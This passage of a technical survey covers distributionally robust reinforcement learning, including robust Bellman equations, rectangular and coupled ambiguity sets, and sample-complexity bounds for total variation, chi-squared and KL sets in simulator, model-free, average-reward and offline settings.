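$$v(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\,\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,v(s')\right].$$

Here v(s) is the best robust value from state s, and $\mathcal U(s,a)$ is the ambiguity set for the next state after action a. In the example, v is the larger of 1 + 0.72v and 0.45 + 0.9v, which gives v = 4.5. Taking the risk once and then playing safe would be worth 4.24.

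To solve the equation, the learner starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as its next guess, and repeats. To see why this converges, suppose two guesses differ by at most d at every state. Their averages under any q then differ by at most d, and so do their lowest averages over all q in the set. Discounting reduces the difference to at most γd, and taking the best action cannot increase it. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution and every starting guess leads to it.

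Starting from zero, the guesses in the example are 1, 1.72, 2.24 and so on. The guess after k rounds is the value of a process with k steps left. The risky action looks better for the first six rounds because a short process has little future reward to lose. From the seventh round on, the safe action is better, and after 54 rounds the guess is within 0.01 of 4.5.

Yang gives a number of rounds that is always enough to produce a policy close to the best robust value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs or rewards no larger than 1, 72 rounds are enough to come within 0.1 of that value. With a discount factor of 0.99, 1,214 rounds are enough.

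### From samples to a policy

For finitely many states and actions, the whole method is as follows:

1. The learner collects N samples of the next state for every state and action, and computes the empirical distributions.
2. It chooses a radius, either from a concentration bound that covers all the state–action pairs together or, if the environment may change, from outside information.
3. It sets v(s) = 0 for every state.
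4. For every state and action, it finds the lowest expected value of v at the next state over the ambiguity set. The dual formulas do this, with v as the payoff.
5. It multiplies this number by γ, adds the immediate reward, and sets v(s) to the result for the best action.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until v hardly changes, then takes the best action in each state as its policy.

If every set contains the true distribution, the policy's true value is at least v(s) from every state s. Following the policy for one step in the true environment and then receiving v at the next state is worth at least v(s), because the minimum in the equation included the true distribution. The same argument applies at the second step, so following the policy for two true steps and then receiving v is also worth at least v(s). As the number of true steps grows, the discounted final v term goes to zero, leaving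 only the policy's true value. Yang uses this argument, with costs instead of rewards, to extend a one-step guarantee to an infinite horizon.

### One choice per state, or one per action

In the equation, nature can choose a separate distribution for each state-action pair. This assumption is called (s, a)-rectangularity. Under the weaker assumption of s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked.

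Grand-Clément's example from the first section shows the difference. From the starting state, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p could be anything from 0 to 1. If nature may choose p separately for each action, it makes both lead to the bad state, and the robust value is zero. If it must choose one p for both, a learner who picks an action by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. At a discount factor of 0.9, this strategy has a value of 2.37, half of what a learner who knew that p was 1 could get.

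The link between the actions is useful only if nature moves without seeing the coin. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, therefore distinguish an adversary that knows the current action from one that does not. The first leads to the equation above. Against the second, the learner chooses a probability φ(a) for each action before nature chooses q:

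$$v(s)=\max_{\varphi}\min_{q\,\in\,\mathcal U(s)}\sum_a\varphi(a)\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid a)\,v(s')\right].$$

Which one is appropriate depends on the application. Prices in a financial market may react to a large trade, so an investor has reason to assume that nature sees the action. In a factory that makes goods to order, the time until the next order probably does not depend on how fast the factory fills the current one. Assuming that it does would make the manager too cautious.

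### Memory and learning

A second modelling choice is whether the learner and nature each act on the whole history, on the current state and the time, or on the current state alone. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, work through 36 combinations and find that the Bellman equation gives the correct robust value in all but five. In the table, a set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

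| Nature's choices | Learner's actions | When the equation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each state and action | Random or deterministic | Never |
| Separate for each state, convex set | Random | Never |
| Separate for each state, non-convex set | Random | Nature uses only the state; the learner also uses the time or the history |
| Separate for each state, any set | Deterministic | The same two cases, and when nature uses the state and time but the learner uses the history |

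The equation fails when the learner can learn about nature's choice and use that knowledge later. Suppose p in Grand-Clément's example is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The equation for random actions still gives 2.37. But a learner with memory can try one action, see where it leads, and reach the good state every time after that, which is worth 4.29. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, nature picks one half and there is nothing to learn, so 2.37 is correct.

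Deterministic policies can fail in a similar way. The equation gives them a value of zero because nature can defeat either action. But if nature has to keep the same p, a learner who alternates between the two actions is guaranteed 2.12.

A nature with a fixed choice is appropriate when the learner believes that the real environment is a Markov decision process with the same states as the simulator. If hidden variables influence what happens, the environment appears to depend on its history, and nature should have a memory too. For a learner with a memory who faces a fixed choice, Wang and colleagues construct a policy that explores and adapts. Its performance approaches the optimum as the discount factor approaches 1, because the learner has more time to benefit from what it has found out.

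### Are rectangular sets too cautious?

Rectangularity allows the worst case to occur in every state at once, which is very unlikely if the uncertainty sets reflect independent sampling errors. Suppose a task has ten stages, and each has succeeded in 90% of 200 trials. The estimated chance of completing all ten is 35%. To have 95% confidence in all ten sets together, the learner needs 99.5% confidence in each, which lowers the worst-case chance of success to about 84.5% per stage and 19% for the whole task. A 95% lower limit calculated directly for the whole task is higher, about 31%, because ten independent estimates would almost never all be that far too high.

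Derman and Mannor say that robust decision processes are hard to use largely because it is hard to construct a set that gives a robust policy without too much caution. Sets with one choice per state remove some of the excess caution, but they link only the actions within a state, so they don't reduce the excess across the ten stages. They also require more computation, because the learner has to solve a small game in every state instead of running a separate one-dimensional search for each action.

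Coupled sets link the environment's choices in different states. "Lightning does not strike twice" (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012), cited by Smirnova and colleagues, uses a coupled set in which the environment may depart from the nominal model only a limited number of times. If at most two of the ten stages can have a success probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the chance of completing the task is about 28% in the worst case. When the learner can see each departure, it can add the number of remaining departures to the state and use a Bellman equation again. With a limit of two departures, this triples the number of states.

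Coupling generally makes the robust value hard to compute. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, point out that without s-rectangularity, computing the robust value of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, even with finitely many states and an uncertainty set described by linear inequalities. The Bellman equation still has a solution, but that solution can be lower than the robust value. They also cite a result that if the equation gives the correct value for every policy, an equivalent problem with an s-rectangular set exists. A learner who needs the equation to give correct values on the original states therefore has to accept rectangularity or something equivalent to it.

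Another response is to keep the sets rectangular but make them smaller. This is possible because, as with one-shot payoffs, the worst case only has to be a valid bound for the value function that matters. With 100 possible next states, a total variation radius of 0.1 requires 3,616 samples and gives a margin of a tenth of the value function's range. For a single value function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin with 150 samples.

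The value function is not fixed in advance, because the learner computes it from the same samples. One way to handle this is to start from a guess, fit the sets to it, solve the robust process, add the resulting value function to a list, and refit the sets to the whole list, repeating until no new value function appears. Each pass requires solving an entire robust decision process. The procedure is valid for a Bayesian learner, whose posterior probabilities do not depend on how it chose the value functions. A learner who uses Hoeffding's inequality needs fresh samples for each new function, or a margin that covers a fine grid of possible value functions.

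Even a very cautious rectangular set gives a valid lower bound. But the bound may be too low to be useful, and the policy may avoid good actions.

### One disturbance behind every transition

In many processes, the learner knows the dynamics except for a random disturbance. A warehouse manager, for example, knows how orders and sales change the stock but not the distribution of demand. Each day of observed demand then helps the learner estimate the transitions from every stock level, so it needs one ambiguity set instead of one for each state and action.

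Yang puts a Wasserstein ball around N observed disturbances. If the disturbances are independent draws from a light-tailed distribution, and the costs and dynamics satisfy some continuity and growth conditions, a radius from Fournier and Guillin's inequality makes the robust cost an upper bound on the true expected cost with the chosen confidence. The policy is still more cautious than necessary, because the Bellman equation uses the worst distribution in the ball separately for each state and action. In the warehouse, the worst case can combine high demand when stock is low with low demand when stock is high, although real demand has the same distribution at every stock level.

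Yang tested the method on an investor who divides wealth at each step between consumption, a riskless asset that returns 2%, and a risky asset whose return averages 8% with a standard deviation of 10%. With ten observed returns, the robust policy's cost on new data was 8% lower than the plug-in policy's, and the difference shrank as the sample grew. However, Yang picked the radius that performed best on new data, which a real investor could not do. The 8% reduction therefore shows what a well-chosen radius can achieve, and a radius from the theorem might do worse.

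Ramani goes further and shows how to choose the sample size and the radius together, so that the robust policy is also close to the true optimum. If the true distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, the robust policy's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most 2ρΔ, where

$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{L_c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_cL_F}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_F)}.$$

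Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step, and $L_c$ and $L_F$ limit how steeply the cost and the next state change with the current state and the disturbance. For an accuracy of ε, the radius can be at most ε/(2Δ). The learner then needs enough samples for a ball this small to contain the true distribution. For disturbances with d ≥ 3 coordinates, the number is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{2\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

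With a discount factor of 0.9 and all three constants equal to 1, Δ is 200. An accuracy of 1, or a tenth of the highest possible total cost, requires a radius of 0.0025. If the disturbance has three coordinates, the expression above is 64 million, and the number of samples required is that figure times a constant that depends on the tails and the confidence level. Halving ε requires eight times as many samples, and raising the discount factor to 0.95 requires 64 times as many.

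In return, the learner gets two guarantees that hold together with the chosen probability. From every starting state, the policy is within ε of the optimum, and its robust cost is an upper bound on its true cost. The assumptions are fairly strong. The disturbances must be independent, the learner must know the dynamics and the costs, and γL_F must be below 1, so that discounting reduces the weight of a gap between two nearby states faster than the dynamics can widen it. The formula for N also assumes tails thinner than those of a normal distribution, which bounded disturbances satisfy.

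If the policy later runs with a different disturbance distribution, Ramani's bound on the excess cost gains a term that is proportional to the distance between the two distributions and does not shrink with more samples.

Wang and colleagues (2024) obtain a much better rate for a different target. They keep the radius fixed and estimate the robust value for that radius. For Wasserstein sets, the error shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, whatever the dimension of the disturbance. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in the worst case. The result holds for every state of a continuous state space at once. It requires known dynamics, bounded rewards, and rewards and dynamics that do not change too steeply. When nature cannot see the current action, the number of actions must also be finite. As Ramani notes, results of this type are not comparable with his, because they measure the distance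 to the best robust value and not to the true optimum.

### Treating a whole episode as one sample

A learner can also build the ambiguity set from complete episodes, which makes the dimension problem worse. In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) study systems whose next state is linear in the current state, the action and a disturbance, and whose cost is quadratic. Each sample is the full sequence of disturbances and measurement errors in one episode. They assume the disturbances have zero mean and light tails, and consider only controllers that respond linearly to measurements.

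They first bound how much worse a given controller can do within the set. For a Wasserstein ball based on squared distances,

$$\text{worst-case cost}\;\le\;\left(1+\frac{\rho\,(2\sigma_{\max}+\rho)}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\right)\times\text{estimated cost},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest standard deviations of the observed disturbances in any direction. If both are 1 and ρ is 0.1, the worst case is at most 21% more expensive. They then show that the robust controller's true cost exceeds the optimum by an amount that grows at most linearly with a small radius, and at most quadratically with a larger one.

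The number of samples they require for a relative excess of ε grows like $1/\varepsilon^d$, where d counts every disturbance in the episode. A system with two state variables and one sensor has 30 disturbances over ten steps, so halving ε takes about a billion times as many episodes. The requirement is this large because the ball must contain the whole distribution, which this control problem does not need. The control cost depends on the distribution only through its variances and covariances, and the learner can estimate these with an error of order $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension.

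Derman and Mannor's set has a similar problem. They assume that each episode has its own transition probabilities, drawn from an unknown distribution, much as patients may respond differently to the same treatment. With high probability, their policy's average value over new draws is at least its robust value. With S states, A actions and n samples, the set's radius shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(SA)). For ten states and four actions, halving the radius takes about a trillion times as many samples.

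The proof also treats the transition frequencies in an episode as if they were its true transition probabilities. If an episode visits a state only once, the estimated probability of whatever happened next is 1, and if it never visits the state, there is no estimate. The radius also shrinks as more transitions are observed from a state, so a single very long episode would justify a small radius even though it contains only one draw from the distribution of models. The regularised form, in which the learner subtracts a penalty from the average value over the episodes, relies on the same radius for its guarantee on new data.

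### Continuous states

With continuous states, the learner cannot store a separate value for each one, so it usually approximates v by a formula with a few adjustable parameters. Value iteration may then fail to converge. The robust Bellman step reduces the largest error at any state, whereas fitting the formula reduces the average squared error. Together, the two steps may reduce neither error, and the guesses can grow without limit.

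Li and colleagues avoid this by restricting the set to mixtures of K simulators that the learner can sample from, such as simulators of a warehouse with low, normal or peak demand. The proportions may differ from state to state. Their method evaluates a fixed policy, improves it, and repeats. The number of samples it needs to reach accuracy ε grows like 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and it requires no limit on the discount factor or on how much the simulators differ. If a linear formula approximates the value function, the approximation error remains. The guarantee covers only these mixtures, so its usefulness depends on how well the simulators were chosen.

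### A set around the agent's own actions

Smirnova and colleagues place a KL ball around π(·|s), the probabilities that the agent's current policy π gives to the actions in state s. The worst case in this ball is π(·|s) with each action's probability multiplied by $e^{-Q(s,a)/\lambda}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1, where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the action and λ depends on the radius. After n(s) visits to a state, the radius is $C\,n(s)^{-\eta}$, where the user chooses the constants C and η.

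The agent alternates between improving its policy and evaluating it cautiously. Let R be the largest possible reward. Smirnova and colleagues state that after N rounds, the largest error in the agent's value estimates is at most $4R/(1-\gamma)^2$ times a quantity of order

$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{S}{N}\right)^{\eta},$$

plus a remainder that depends on the initial guess. The remainder shrinks like $\gamma^N$ and vanishes quickly, so the first part determines the speed.

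The proof supports only a rate of $N^{-\eta/2}$, which is slower than the stated $N^{-\eta}$. It uses Pinsker's inequality, under which a KL radius of ϵ can change the action probabilities by an amount of order √ϵ, but the next line has ϵ instead of √ϵ. At the recommended η of 0.5, halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four times as many. The estimates still converge, and setting η to 1 would restore the rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

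Two problems with the method are harder to fix. First, a state with fewer than N/S visits after N rounds gets a radius of zero, so the agent is least cautious where it has the least experience. Second, in the basic version, the improved policy normally takes a single best action in each state. A KL ball around such a policy contains only that policy, for the same reason that a KL ball leaves out an opponent's unseen moves. The caution therefore has an effect only if the policy keeps some randomness.

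The stated safety guarantee, that the cautious values never exceed the true ones, also compares the cautious evaluation with an exact one. It does not cover errors in Q itself, which are the concern when a learner has few samples.

Smirnova and colleagues tested a version of the method that uses random policies and replaces the worst case with an approximate penalty on the variance of Q. They trained two simulated walking robots with and without it. Over 100 test runs, the method lowered the standard deviation of the return by 76% for one robot and 78% for the other, while the average return hardly changed. This is a good result, but both robots were tested in the same simulator they were trained in.

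## How many samples a robust policy needs

Robust value iteration runs on any number of samples, but with too few it may return a policy far from the best robust one. The number of samples needed depends on the shape and size of the ambiguity set, and on whether the learner can sample every state and action at will.

### The question, and the answer without robustness

Most results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action. It supplies N samples for each of the S × A pairs, so NSA in total. The samples come from the nominal model, which the learner does not know. The radius ρ is fixed, as protection against a changed environment. The learner puts a ball of radius ρ around each empirical distribution, runs robust value iteration and obtains a policy π̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, it wants

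$$V^{*}_{\rho}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}_{\rho}(s)\;\le\;\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\rho}$ is the robust value of a policy π over the balls around the true nominal model, and $V^{*}_{\rho}$ is the highest robust value of any policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

Without robustness, at ρ = 0, the total is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

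apart from logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues present a method that reaches this number and a proof that no method can do substantially better. At γ = 0.99 values can be as high as 100, and an accuracy of ε = 1 takes on the order of a million samples per pair.

### From one backup to a whole policy

A basic proof for total variation sets starts with a single state and action and a fixed function v that gives the value of each next state. In the dual formula for the worst case, the next-state distribution p enters only through an ordinary average, that of v with its high values cut off at some level α. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in all the cumulative frequencies of a sample at once, so it controls this average for every α together. With probability at least 1 − δ, replacing p by the empirical distribution changes the worst case by at most

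$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

By the union bound, the same holds for all S × A pairs simultaneously if we replace δ with δ/(SA). We call the resulting error e.

The error then accumulates because the learner uses estimated distributions at every step. Let v be the best robust value function and d the largest difference between v and the learner's estimate of it. One robust backup multiplies any existing difference by at most γ and adds an error of at most γe. So d ≤ γ(d + e), which gives d ≤ γe/(1 − γ). With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, about 30,000 samples per pair are enough to estimate the best robust value to within 1 with 95% confidence.

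Knowing the best value is not enough to find a good policy. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value can lose up to 2d/(1 − γ) in total if the estimates are off by up to d. Keeping this loss to at most 1 requires d to be at most 0.05, which takes 400 times as many samples, or about 12 million per pair.

A better proof applies the concentration step directly to the learner's own value function, which is not independent of the samples. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, get around this by making the bound hold for a fine grid of possible value functions. The grid has S dimensions, which adds a factor of S to the number of samples:

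$$N\;\ge\;\frac{72\gamma^2S}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{144\gamma SA}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For the small process above, this comes to about 98 million samples per pair, which is more than the crude argument gives. But this number grows more slowly than the crude one as γ approaches 1.

Shi, Li and colleagues remove the factor of S with a leave-one-out argument in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They compare the learner's value function with that of an auxiliary process built without the samples from one particular state. The auxiliary function is independent of those samples, so ordinary concentration bounds apply to it, and it is close enough to the learner's function for the bound to carry over. They also measure the error by the variance of the next state's value instead of its full range. The variances along a path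 cannot all be large, which removes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The constants are still enormous. The last inequality in Shi and colleagues' proof multiplies the error by 1,508, so N includes a factor of about 2.3 million. The theorems are useful for showing how the number of samples scales, not how many to collect. Panaganti and Kalathil trained robust policies for a gambler who bets on coin flips until the balance reaches $100 or zero, with a nominal coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They used 100, 500 and 3,000 samples per pair, and with the larger samples the results were close to those of the exact robust policy. The non-robust policy did much worse once the coin became less favourable.

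### Why total variation can need fewer samples

Panaganti and Kalathil's bound for total variation was of order S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) in total. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) proved a similar one, with an additional factor of 1/ρ². Both exceed the non-robust requirement, and the lower bounds of the time were below it, so nobody could say whether robustness made learning harder or easier. Shi and colleagues settled the question for total variation. The number of samples that suffices is of order

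$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

for ε up to $\sqrt{1/\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}}$, and their lower bound matches it up to logarithmic factors unless ρ is close to 1. Clavier and colleagues (2024) later obtained the same formula for sets based on general L_p distances.

The number of samples is the same as in the non-robust case when ρ is below 1 − γ, and smaller when ρ is above it. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the leading term falls from a million samples per state-action pair to 100,000.

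The saving comes from what nature does with its budget. Whatever action the learner takes, nature can move a probability of ρ to the worst state. If M and m are the highest and lowest robust values of a policy, then

$$M\le 1+\gamma\left[(1-\rho)M+\rho m\right]\quad\text{and}\quad m\ge\gamma m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M-m\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}.$$

Robustness therefore affects differences in value between states like a lower discount factor, γ(1 − ρ) instead of γ. In the example, this factor is 0.891, and robust values differ by at most 9.2 between states, compared with at most 100 without robustness. An error in a transition probability matters only to the extent that the next states have different values, so the same error has less effect with robustness.

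The lower bound uses two processes that are hard to tell apart. In each, the start state gives no reward, and one of its two actions leads to a rewarding state with a probability p slightly above max{1 − γ, ρ}. The other action's probability is lower by Δ, and the learner does not know which action is better. Choosing the wrong one lowers the value by about Δ/((1 − γ)p), so to be accurate to within ε, the learner must detect a difference of about ε(1 − γ)p. Telling apart two probabilities near p that differ by Δ takes about p/Δ² samples. Substituting ε(1 − γ)p for Δ gives the formula above.

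The robust problem needs fewer samples for the same ε, but this does not mean that robustness saves data, because the two problems estimate different quantities. An ε of 1 is 1% of the possible range of values in the non-robust problem with γ = 0.99, but 11% of the range in the robust one. To get the error below a given share of the range, the robust problem needs about ten times as many samples as the non-robust one.

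### Why χ² sets need more

The best current bounds for χ² sets, from Chen and colleagues, are higher than the non-robust sample count at every non-negligible radius. The next table gives them as multiples of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It also includes KL sets with a radius between 1 − γ and 1. In the table, p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The last column assumes γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.01.

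| Set | Enough | Necessary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\min\{1,\frac{1-\gamma}{\rho}\}$ | the same | 0.1 |
| χ² | $1+\frac{\max\{\sqrt\rho,\,\rho\}}{1-\gamma}$ | $1+\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$ | 11 to 33 |
| KL | $\min\{e^{2\rho/p_{\min}},\,1+\frac{2\sqrt\rho}{p_{\min}},\,\frac{2}{p_{\min}}\}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}$ | $\max\{1,\,\frac{\rho e^{\rho}}{1-\gamma},\,\frac{\rho^2(1-\gamma)}{p_{\min}}\}$ | 11 to 96 |

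The difference in scale between the radii does not explain the gap. A χ² ball of radius 0.04 lies entirely inside a total variation ball of radius 0.1, yet the smaller ball requires between 5 and 21 times the non-robust number of samples, while the larger one requires a tenth of that number.

The reason is how the two balls treat rare events. Suppose an action causes a breakdown with probability p. In a total variation ball, nature can raise this to p + ρ, so an error in p passes through unchanged. In a χ² ball, nature can raise it to

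$$p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

When p is small, the square root is very steep, so a small error in p becomes a large error in the worst case, for example when the true p is 0.001 and there are 1,000 samples.

| Breakdowns observed | Worst case, total variation (ρ = 0.1) | Worst case, χ² (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.103 | 0.020 |

There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no breakdowns. The χ² learner then treats breakdowns as impossible, although their correct worst-case probability is 1.1%. The total variation learner is barely affected, because most of its worst-case probability comes from ρ rather than the data.

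The first version of Shi and colleagues' paper gave an upper bound of SA(1 + ρ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is too high when the radius ρ is small. Chen and colleagues' upper bound is tight, up to logarithmic factors, when ρ is below about (1 − γ)² or above about 1. Between those values, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1/(1-\gamma)}$.

### KL sets and the rarest transition

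The KL bounds have improved steadily. Panaganti and Kalathil's bound contained the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Yang, Zhang and Zhang replaced this factor with 1/p_min², and Shi and Chi reduced that to 1/p_min and removed a factor of S. These bounds still grew without limit as ρ went to zero, although the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

The bounds in the table come from *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, November 2026). When ρ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, their upper bound falls to the number of samples needed for non-robust learning, as it should. For radii around 1, their lower bound exceeds the non-robust number by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), so a better proof could not remove the need for extra samples.

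They also cover radii of log(1/p_min) and above, where nature can put all the probability on the worst possible next state. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, which takes about SA/p_min samples, whatever the required accuracy. With ten states, four actions and p_min = 0.01, about 900 samples per state-action pair reveal every possible next state with 95% confidence. However, the learner has to know p_min to be sure that its radius is in this range, and people rarely want a policy that plans for the worst possible event at every step.

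Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds do not always match. Wang and colleagues state that the gap is at most the larger of 1/(1 − γ) and (1 − γ)/p_min. But in their own tables, when p_min is below (1 − γ)² and the radius ρ is just under 1 − γ, the gap is √ρ/p_min, which is larger than either. So for processes with very rare transitions, the number of samples that a KL-robust policy needs is still uncertain by a wide margin.

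### Learning from one sample at a time

The methods so far estimate the whole nominal model, which can take S²A numbers. For 1,000 states and ten actions that is ten million. Q-learning stores only a table Q(s, a) of estimated action values, or 10,000 numbers. After observing a reward r and a next state s′, it moves the entry for (s, a) a small step towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b).$$

This target is noisy but right on average, and the noise cancels over many small steps.

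A robust version needs a target whose average is the worst case over the ball. Computing the worst case over a KL ball around a single sample does not give such a target, because that ball contains only the observed outcome and the worst case is just that outcome's value. These targets average to the ordinary expected value, so the algorithm would learn the non-robust policy.

More samples reduce the bias but do not remove it. The worst-case value is a convex function of the distribution at the centre of the ball, so by Jensen's inequality its estimate is too high on average. For the Left–Right opponent, if the true probability of Left is 0.7 and the KL radius is 0.05, reply A has a robust value of 0.10. The estimate averages 0.40 from one sample, 0.27 from two and 0.18 from four.

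Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, remove the bias with a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo. They start from the one-sample estimate and add a random correction. For each state and action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a random level n, with probability $g(1-g)^n$ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. It draws $2^{n+1}$ samples of the next state.
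3. It computes the worst-case value from all the samples, and again from each half of them. The correction is the first result minus the average of the other two.
4. It divides the correction by the probability of the level it drew and adds it to the value of the first sample.

The average correction at level 0 is the change in the estimate from one sample to two, which is −0.13 in the example. At level 1 it is the change from two samples to four, which is −0.09. The algorithm divides each correction by the probability of drawing its level to make up for how rarely it draws that level, so the average of the result includes every correction in full. Together, the average corrections take the estimate from 0.40 to 0.10.

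The number of samples doubles with each level, so the expected number is finite only if g is above 1/2. A larger g makes high levels rarer, and dividing their corrections by small probabilities can produce very large estimates. The corrections shrink roughly by half from one level to the next, which keeps the variance finite as long as g is below 3/4. An earlier robust Q-learning algorithm by Liu and colleagues (2022) used a g below 1/2, so each step required an infinite number of samples in expectation. At g = 5/8, a step takes ten samples per pair on average, five of the next state and five of the reward, which is also uncertain in this model.

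The resulting bound on the expected number of samples is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,p_{\min}^6\,\rho^4},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where p_min now covers rewards as well as transitions. This was the first finite bound for robust learning without a model, but it is very large. If p_min is 0.01, the factor involving it is already 10¹². The proof also needs 1 − e^(−ρ) to be at most p_min/2, so ρ can be no larger than about 0.005 in this case. Wang and colleagues themselves think that most of these exponents are too high, and one of their simulations suggests (1 − γ)⁴ instead of (1 − γ)⁵.

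In an inventory problem with eight equally likely levels of demand, they tested the algorithm with a radius of 0.5, although the theorem only covers radii up to about 0.06. The algorithm still converged at the expected rate, and with much less variation than Liu and colleagues' algorithm.

The bias does not have to be zero. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, return to the simple estimate from a batch of samples and control its bias. For small radii, this needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²p_min³) samples, and a version with less noise in its updates lowers the exponent of 1 − γ to four. Neither bound depends on ρ, so they no longer blow up as the radius shrinks. The factor of 1/p_min³ is still much worse than anything in the model-based bounds, so on present evidence, using the smaller table requires considerably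 more samples.

### Average reward

Some systems, such as a telephone network, run indefinitely, and there is no good reason to discount later rewards, so the learner maximises the long-run average reward per step. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave a finite-sample guarantee for KL and related sets with a small radius. They assume that, under every policy, the state of the nominal process becomes nearly independent of its starting state within about t steps. Their method then needs on the order of SAt²/ε² samples.

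For total variation sets, the discounted problem gives a bound for average reward. Let H bound the difference between a policy's robust values in any two states, for every policy and discount factor. The corresponding quantity in the average-reward literature is the span of the bias, which measures the total benefit of a good starting state. A policy's robust average reward is at least 1 − γ times its lowest discounted robust value, and at most (1 − γ)H more than that. A policy within ε′ of the best discounted value is therefore within (1 − γ)(ε′ + H) of the best average. If the permitted error is ε, setting 1 − γ to ε/(2H) limits the error from discounting to ε/2.

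If ρ is at least ε/(2H), Shi and colleagues' theorem then gives a number of samples per pair of order

$$\frac{\max\{1/\rho,\;H^2\}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The radius sets the leading term when the span H is below $1/\sqrt\rho$, and the span sets it when H is above that. At a radius of ρ = 0.1, the threshold is about 3.2. For an accuracy of ε = 0.01, the leading term is then 100,000 samples with a span of 3 and 640,000 with a span of 8. When the radius is below ε/(2H), the robust problem is nearly the same as the ordinary one, and the same argument gives H/ε³ as long as H is below 2/ε.

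Robustness over a total variation ball also limits H to at most 1/ρ, because nature can always send the learner to the worst state. Without robustness, H can be infinite, since a process may contain two regions with no path between them.

### Learning from records

A hospital has to learn from records of past treatments, because it can't try treatments on patients at will as it could in a simulator. The doctors who chose those past treatments weren't aiming to try every option equally often.

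Early guarantees for robust learning from records assumed that the records cover every state-action pair. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved the first finite-sample bound of this kind, for KL sets, with a constant that depends exponentially on 1/(1 − γ). Shi and colleagues extend their own bounds to this setting by replacing SA with 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the share of records belonging to the rarest state-action pair. With 40 pairs in equal shares, 1/μ_min is 40 and the requirement stays the same. If one pair makes up only one record in 10,000, the requirement grows 250-fold, even if that pair involves a treatment no sensible policy would use.

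Ignoring the gaps in the records does not work. Suppose a risky treatment appears once and the patient recovered. A KL or χ² ball of any radius around this single observation includes no other outcome, so the treatment looks safe and a robust learner will choose it.

Shi and Chi guard against this by subtracting a penalty for pairs with few records, an approach known as pessimism. With this penalty, a learner avoids the treatment that worked once unless its robust value is far above that of the alternatives. The learner no longer needs records of every pair, because a bad action with few records only looks worse than it is.

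It does need records of the pairs that the best robust policy would encounter, and robustness makes this condition stricter. The policy has to work under every model in the set, and some of these models lead to states that are rare in the records. A KL radius of 0.1, for instance, lets nature raise the probability of a complication from 0.1% to 3.7%. In the worst case, the policy then spends 37 times as much of its time on complications as the records do, and its value depends on how well it handles them. For records that cover all pairs evenly, Shi and Chi's bound is of order

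$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,p_{\min}\,\rho^2}.$$

The factor of 1/ρ² again does not appear in the non-robust problem, and Wang and colleagues' results with a simulator suggest that a better analysis could remove it.

### Learning by acting

A learner that acts in the nominal environment can choose its actions but not its state. For total variation uncertainty sets, this limitation can make learning a robust policy impossible.

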